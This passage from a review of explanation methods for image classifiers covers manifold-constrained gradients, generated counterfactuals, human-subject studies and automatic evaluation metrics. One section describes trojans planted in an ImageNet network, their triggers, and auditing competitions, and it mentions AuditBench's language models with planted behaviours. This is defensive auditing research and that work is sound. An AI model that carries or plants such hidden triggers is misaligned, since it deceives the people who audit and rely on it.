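Ilyas and colleagues object more broadly that methods such as SmoothGrad, which make explanations clearer by imposing assumptions about how they should look, hide features that the model uses to predict. In their view, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on such features, so the training has to change. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports the idea that training can remove them. On synthetic data whose features were fragile or robust by design, adversarial training dropped exactly the fragile ones.

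Ilyas and colleagues did not measure how much a generative model hides, but one could test this by passing their relabelled images through an autoencoder before training the new network. If the network's accuracy fell to chance, the autoencoder would have erased the patterns. The amount hidden probably varies by task. In the brain-scan study by Jin and colleagues, the classifier was almost as accurate on reconstructions as on the original scans, so it could do without most of what the VAE removed. It may still have used those details when they were available, since a classifier can often fall back on other features.

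### Planted triggers

Leaving the manifold matters most when an auditor is looking for behaviour that never appears on ordinary data. One example is a trojan, a flaw that someone plants in a network so that a trigger, such as a sticker, causes a chosen error. If the trigger never appears in normal data and the network's outputs on those data match a clean network's, the projected gradients there also match and contain no information about the trigger. A search through a generator that can't produce the trigger will also miss it.

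The raw gradient can also miss a trojan. If the units that detect the trigger are inactive on a normal photograph, they contribute nothing to the gradient there. An auditor therefore needs to search for inputs that activate the trojan and decide how far to constrain that search.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet, of three types:

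- **Patches.** A small picture pasted into a photograph was the trigger. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- **Styles.** The trigger was a change in the texture of the whole image, for example to look like jaguar fur.
- **Natural features.** The trigger was an object that was already in some photographs. Forks made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

The first experiment ran 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch. Even with these images, which a real auditor would rarely have, most methods were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

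They then tested nine methods that create images from scratch to reveal what triggers a given output. For each method, 100 people looked at the images it produced and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked for the style triggers.

Several of the best methods used a generator or natural images. One adjusted the latent code of an image generator to produce a patch, and another trained the generator itself. A third, SNAFUE, looked for natural images that affected the network in the same way as these synthetic patches. The success of these methods does not contradict the worry about constrained searches, because they constrained only the patch. They pasted it into an unrelated photograph, and the combined image could be quite unrealistic. Constraining only parts of an image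 can make a trigger recognisable and still let the search reach combinations that never occur in real data.

The experiment does not isolate the benefit of the generator, because the methods also differed in other ways. One of the most successful methods used no model of real images and produced a pattern that strongly activated the target class.

A later competition used the same network. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that an entry with a fine-tuned generator set a new record for helping people identify the 12 known trojans. Entrants also tried to find four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries found all four. One was the record-setting entry, and the other used no generator but compared how sensitive the trojaned network and a clean one were to a long list of concepts. The secret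 triggers were everyday objects that appear in real photographs, so finding them did not require searching far from the data. Style triggers remained hard to identify.

The entries also differed in how strongly they constrained their images. One imposed very weak assumptions, to avoid images that "look sensible but may not faithfully represent what the model has truly learned". It found three of the four secret triggers. Another, called FEUD, recovered a rough trigger by following gradients, then described it in words and used a diffusion model to redraw it. It produced the most realistic pictures and also found three triggers, but guessed "basket" instead of "carrot". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds that FEUD struggled with triggers other than patches, especially styles. Redrawing an image can make a correct clue easier to recognise, but it can also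 turn a vague clue into a convincing picture of the wrong object. To check for this, an auditor can put the redrawn object into new photographs and see whether the network makes the predicted error.

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with planted behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that needed only the model's responses, and the most effective of these used other models to write varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped too. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the agent's results, so a method that reveals a flaw on its own may not help an investigator find it.

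## Whether the resulting features are easier to understand

In their paper on FreeMCG, Kim and colleagues write that gradients on the data manifold produce results "well-aligned with human perception". Their theorem is about geometry alone, so the part about people needs separate evidence. Calling an explanation "more interpretable" can mean four different things:

- The picture looks structured.
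- Different people describe it in the same way.
- People can predict the model's outputs better after seeing it.
- The feature that people name really drives the model's outputs.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. A random tangent vector looks structured on MNIST32 even though it has nothing to do with the classifier. Someone may also know which feature a model uses but still predict its outputs badly because the feature is hard to see in a new image.

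### Appearance and agreement

Several studies measured only people's impressions of the pictures, and people can be satisfied with a clear explanation even if it is wrong. For example, the students recruited by Bordt and colleagues found better aligned attributions more structured. *GANterfactual* reports that non-experts were more satisfied with counterfactuals from a GAN than with saliency maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation.

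In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, five ophthalmologists classified 20 real and 20 generated retinal images as healthy or diseased. They were right about 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones, so the generated changes probably included signs that doctors recognise. But with only 200 judgements, the odds of a correct answer on a generated image could plausibly be from 0.41 to 1.65 times those on a real one. The test also does not show whether the classifier relied on the same signs, because it measured only the doctors' diagnoses.

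*Explaining in Style* tested agreement more directly. Participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then picked which of two others showed that attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants described the changes in one to four words. For every attribute but one, all the descriptions had a word in common. For example, everyone wrote "glasses" for the top attribute of a classifier that judged people's age.

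People can agree on what an attribute is even when the classifier hardly uses it. *Explaining in Style* compared StylEx with Wu and colleagues' earlier method of choosing style values, using a classifier of healthy and sick leaves. Participants recognised the two sets of attributes about equally well (92% and 91%). But changing up to ten of the StylEx attributes reversed the classifier's prediction for 91.2% of images, compared with 14.6% for the other set.

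*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) presents DiffEx, a method that uses a diffusion model to edit named attributes in a photograph and ranks them by their effect on a classifier's output. Thirty-five participants looked at edited pictures of birds and chose, from four options, the attribute that best explained each edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, which overlays a heat map on the image.

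The DiffEx participants had also seen the attribute's name, which gave them a large advantage. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the attribute the researchers had edited, whether or not the classifier relied on it. With DiffEx, 91% of answers for feather texture were correct, but the supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion* shows that editing feather texture changed the classifier's score by only 0.04 on average.

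### A test with known biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people could find the features a model relies on. They generated images of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. In a narrow range between these positions, the legs do not reveal the class. There, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped a classifier tell them apart.

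Sixt and colleagues also made the blocks mostly round for obvious Stretchies and mostly cubic for obvious Peekies, but shape gave no extra help in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class. Since a network may not learn every bias in its training data, they changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the classifier responded.

The classifier was an invertible network with a linear layer on top. An image with code $z$ has score $w^\top z + b$, so the gradient of the score with respect to the code is $w$ everywhere. Moving the code to $z + \alpha w$ changes the score by $\alpha \, w^\top w$, and inverting the network at the new code gives the counterfactual image. The same network classified and generated the images, so no separate generator could leave out what the classifier used.

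They compared these counterfactuals with two alternatives. One was a grid of 50 example images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's output. The other highlighted regions of images that matched "concepts", patterns extracted automatically from the network's internal activations. In a preliminary study of the grid, only 49% of the 43 participants recognised that colour was relevant, so it left room for improvement.

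The main study had 240 participants, all with academic degrees, and 80 saw each type of explanation. After watching tutorial videos and passing comprehension tests, they judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. They earned a bonus for correct answers. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192.

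The first two columns of numbers show how the classifier responded when only that attribute changed. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the classifier's response that a linear fit to the attribute explains. The other columns show the percentage of participants who judged the attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Predictions reversed | $R^2$ | Example grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
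| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.933 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 3.5% (turning), 3.6% (bending) | 0.001 or less | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). They helped people recognise the legs and the colour but made them worse at judging the background. All three differences were statistically significant, although Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons. People did worse with the concepts than they would have by guessing (50%).

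The error about the background arose because the counterfactuals changed the background slightly along with the rest of the image. According to measurements from a separate network trained to measure the attributes, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one participants noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

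The correct answers also depend on how the study defines "relevant". Changing the posture reversed almost as many predictions as changing the block shape, but only shape counted as relevant, because it tended to push the score in a consistent direction while posture pushed it in a random one. A participant could therefore reasonably call posture relevant and still be wrong by the study's definition.

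The counterfactuals' small overall lead may be overstated. Sixt and colleagues excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group but only nine from the grid group. If some of the 18 misunderstood the task because the counterfactuals confused them, excluding them raised that group's average.

### Predicting the model and learning the classes

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 participants saw five training images with a classifier's predictions, then tried to predict its output for seven new images. During training, some participants also received feature attributions, some received an uninformative explanation and some received no explanation. Those given uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those given none. An experiment that compares a new method only with an uninformative explanation can therefore make the method look useful even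 if it helps no more than giving no explanation.

Fewer studies have tested generated images this way. Sixt and colleagues mention an earlier study by Mertes and colleagues, in which participants used counterfactuals to predict a network's outputs. In the mug-shot study, viewers became better at guessing which of two morphs had the higher predicted risk. Because the test images were also morphs, this result does not show how well viewers would predict the model's output for real photographs.

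Generated images can certainly teach people something. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, used them to teach two distinctions that are hard to see. One was between monarch and viceroy butterflies, and the other between two types of simulated black hole. Their method represents an image by a vector $c$ and shifts it by the difference between the average vectors of the two classes:

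$$\hat c = c + \omega \, (\bar c_{\text{target}} - \bar c_{\text{original}}).$$

A diffusion model then turns $\hat c$ into an image while keeping most of the original's structure, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the change. For each distinction, three groups of ten people studied for three minutes and then classified 50 images. One group studied ordinary images of both classes. The other two studied videos of images changing class, made by DIFFusion for one group and by the best competing method for the other.

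| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Videos from the competing method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The gains are large for three minutes of study, though the groups were small. The competing method's videos were no better than ordinary images, so watching one class turn into another is not enough by itself. But DIFFusion showed participants how the two classes differ in the data, rather than explaining a classifier. A classifier trained on the same data might rely on only one of those differences. For two species of grass, DIFFusion changed the surroundings more than the plants, because the species grow in different climates. This reveals a bias in the dataset, whether or not a classifier has learned it.

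### What automatic tests reward

Human studies are slow, so most papers rely on automatic tests. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest, and records the classifier's output after each step. If $x^{(-k)}$ is the image after the first $k$ of its $d$ pixels have gone, the score is

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(-k)}\big).$$

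A deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance, starting with the highest, and a low score is good because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

Both tests create images that never occur in real data. Painting a third of the pixels grey in a photograph of a dog may lower the classifier's confidence because of the grey patches themselves, rather than because they hide the dog. Filling the gaps with a generative model makes the images more realistic, but if the explanation uses the same model, that model's errors affect both the test and the explanation.

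This can put a constrained explanation at a disadvantage. For example, the earlier model is $4x_1 - 2x_2$, with all data on the line $x_1 = x_2$. At (1, 1) the output is 2. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes it to −2, while setting $x_2$ to zero changes it to 4. The raw gradient, (4, −2), ranks $x_1$ first and gets a deletion score of −1. The projected gradient, (1, 1), ranks the inputs equally. If the tie is broken at random, its average score is 0.5, which is worse. The raw gradient scores better because it correctly describes the model at inputs like (0, 1), which never occur.

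ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids the unfamiliar images by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and training a new network on what remains. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace. But this tests the data as much as the original model. In the thermometer example, the original model uses only the first of two identical readings. Deleting that reading and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the second, so the only input the original model uses would score as unimportant.

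The deleted region can also reveal the label. If an explanation outlines a handwritten digit perfectly, deleting those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the digit, which the new network can learn to recognize. And an explanation can do well in ROAR without using the classifier, as Bordt and colleagues' ranking by tangent space did.

A sanity check replaces some or all of the classifier's learned parameters with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the classifier has learned. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* notes that many saliency maps fail this check and often act like edge detectors. This is particularly dangerous for skin cancer because doctors also look at a lesion's border, so a map that only traces edges can seem medically meaningful.

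Constrained gradients can pass the classifier-randomisation check too easily. Randomising the classifier changes its gradient, and therefore the projected gradient. But the projected gradient is still a tangent vector, and may look just as meaningful as before. The check tests whether the picture depends on the classifier, but not how much of its apparent meaning comes from the generator.

Realism scores such as FID mainly measure how good the generator is. A method that returned the original photograph unchanged would produce perfectly realistic images but explain nothing. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the classifier's features is more useful than a beautiful one that does not.

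Even realism combined with a changed prediction is weak evidence. On all six of their datasets, Chiquier and colleagues' images changed the predictions of separately trained classifiers at least 98% of the time, although they used those classifiers only to choose the strength of the edit. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, generate counterfactuals for medical images without a classifier. They swap the factors that distinguish healthy people from patients, and regard independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. That independence is useful for studying a disease, but someone auditing a classifier needs to see its biases.

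Closeness to the manifold is the least informative score for a method designed to achieve it. A gradient projected onto the tangent space lies entirely within that space, so its tangent fraction is always 1, even if the classifier's parameters are random. Measuring with a different estimate of the tangent space would make a perfect score less automatic, but the score would still measure how well the method follows the data, not the classifier.

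### Realism and usefulness in the same experiment

Bender and colleagues used a test that depends less on appearance. They trained classifiers on data with a planted false clue, generated counterfactuals, and gave these to a simulated user who knew the true labels. The simulated user's corrections became new training data. They then measured what share of the classifier's errors disappeared on test data without the false clue:

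$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

One dataset contained a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determined the label, but the background's brightness usually matched it, and the classifier had learned to rely on the background. Bender and colleagues compared their method, SCE, with three others. All four used a diffusion model to keep images realistic. SCE also searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, limits how many features change, and makes each new counterfactual differ from the previous ones.

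| Method | Predictions changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| SCE without the manifold constraint | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| SCE without smoothing | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Removing the manifold constraint cut the gain from 93.4% to 32.8%, which is some of the best evidence that the constraint makes explanations more useful. But even without it, SCE did better than the three competing methods that had one. On this dataset, the constraint helped only when combined with a search that could find the feature the classifier used.

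The gain is a more convincing measure than the paper's check for adversarial examples, which tests counterfactuals on a newly trained copy of the classifier. That check favours SCE, because SCE also searches with a trained copy. However, the simulated user reads every image perfectly, so a high gain shows that the images contain useful information but not that a person would notice it.

### A fair comparison

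An experiment could test all four meanings of "interpretable" on the same model:

1. Train one classifier on synthetic images like those of Sixt and colleagues, and measure how it responds when each attribute changes alone.
2. Explain the same predictions with raw gradients, projected gradients and a search in a generative model. Show each as both a map and an altered image, so that the format does not decide the result.
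3. Repeat the generator-based explanations with the classifier's parameters randomised.
4. Give another group the same number of example images, sorted by the classifier's output, with no further explanation.
5. Assign participants to groups at random. Ask them to rate how structured the pictures are and to describe what changes, before they see any list of attributes.
6. Ask them to predict the classifier's output for new images. In some of these, separate attributes that normally occur together.
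7. Compare the features they named with the measured effects.

The randomised classifier is the most important control. A latent step exaggerates whatever the decoder changes most strongly, such as the pose or lighting of a face, even if the gradient is random. Viewers might therefore agree on how to describe morphs that contain no information about a trained classifier. Only agreement beyond the level found with the randomised classifier would support the explanation.

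Images that separate normally correlated attributes matter because raw and projected gradients give different predictions for them. Researchers should therefore report results for these images separately from results for images where the correlation holds.

Existing studies contain most of the parts, but not together:

| Study | Viewers | Relevant features known | Compared with and without the constraint | Uninformative control |
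|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | People | Yes | No | No |
| Bender and colleagues | Simulated | Yes, in synthetic data | Yes | No |
| *Sparks of Explainability* | People | In one task | No | Yes |
| Ludwig and Mullainathan | People | In the trial with age | One example only | No |

*DEXTER* (2025) comes close to the missing control. It describes a study in which classifiers were trained with and without a gender bias, and participants rated how well text reports reflected the bias or its absence. Including the unbiased classifier can expose a method that reports bias even where there is none. But it is still a trained classifier, so the study does not show what people would read into images that reflect only the generator.

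Sixt and colleagues published their dataset, model and study materials, and estimated that comparing one new explanation with their example grid would cost about £1,400. The full design needs several more groups, but much of the preparation is already done.
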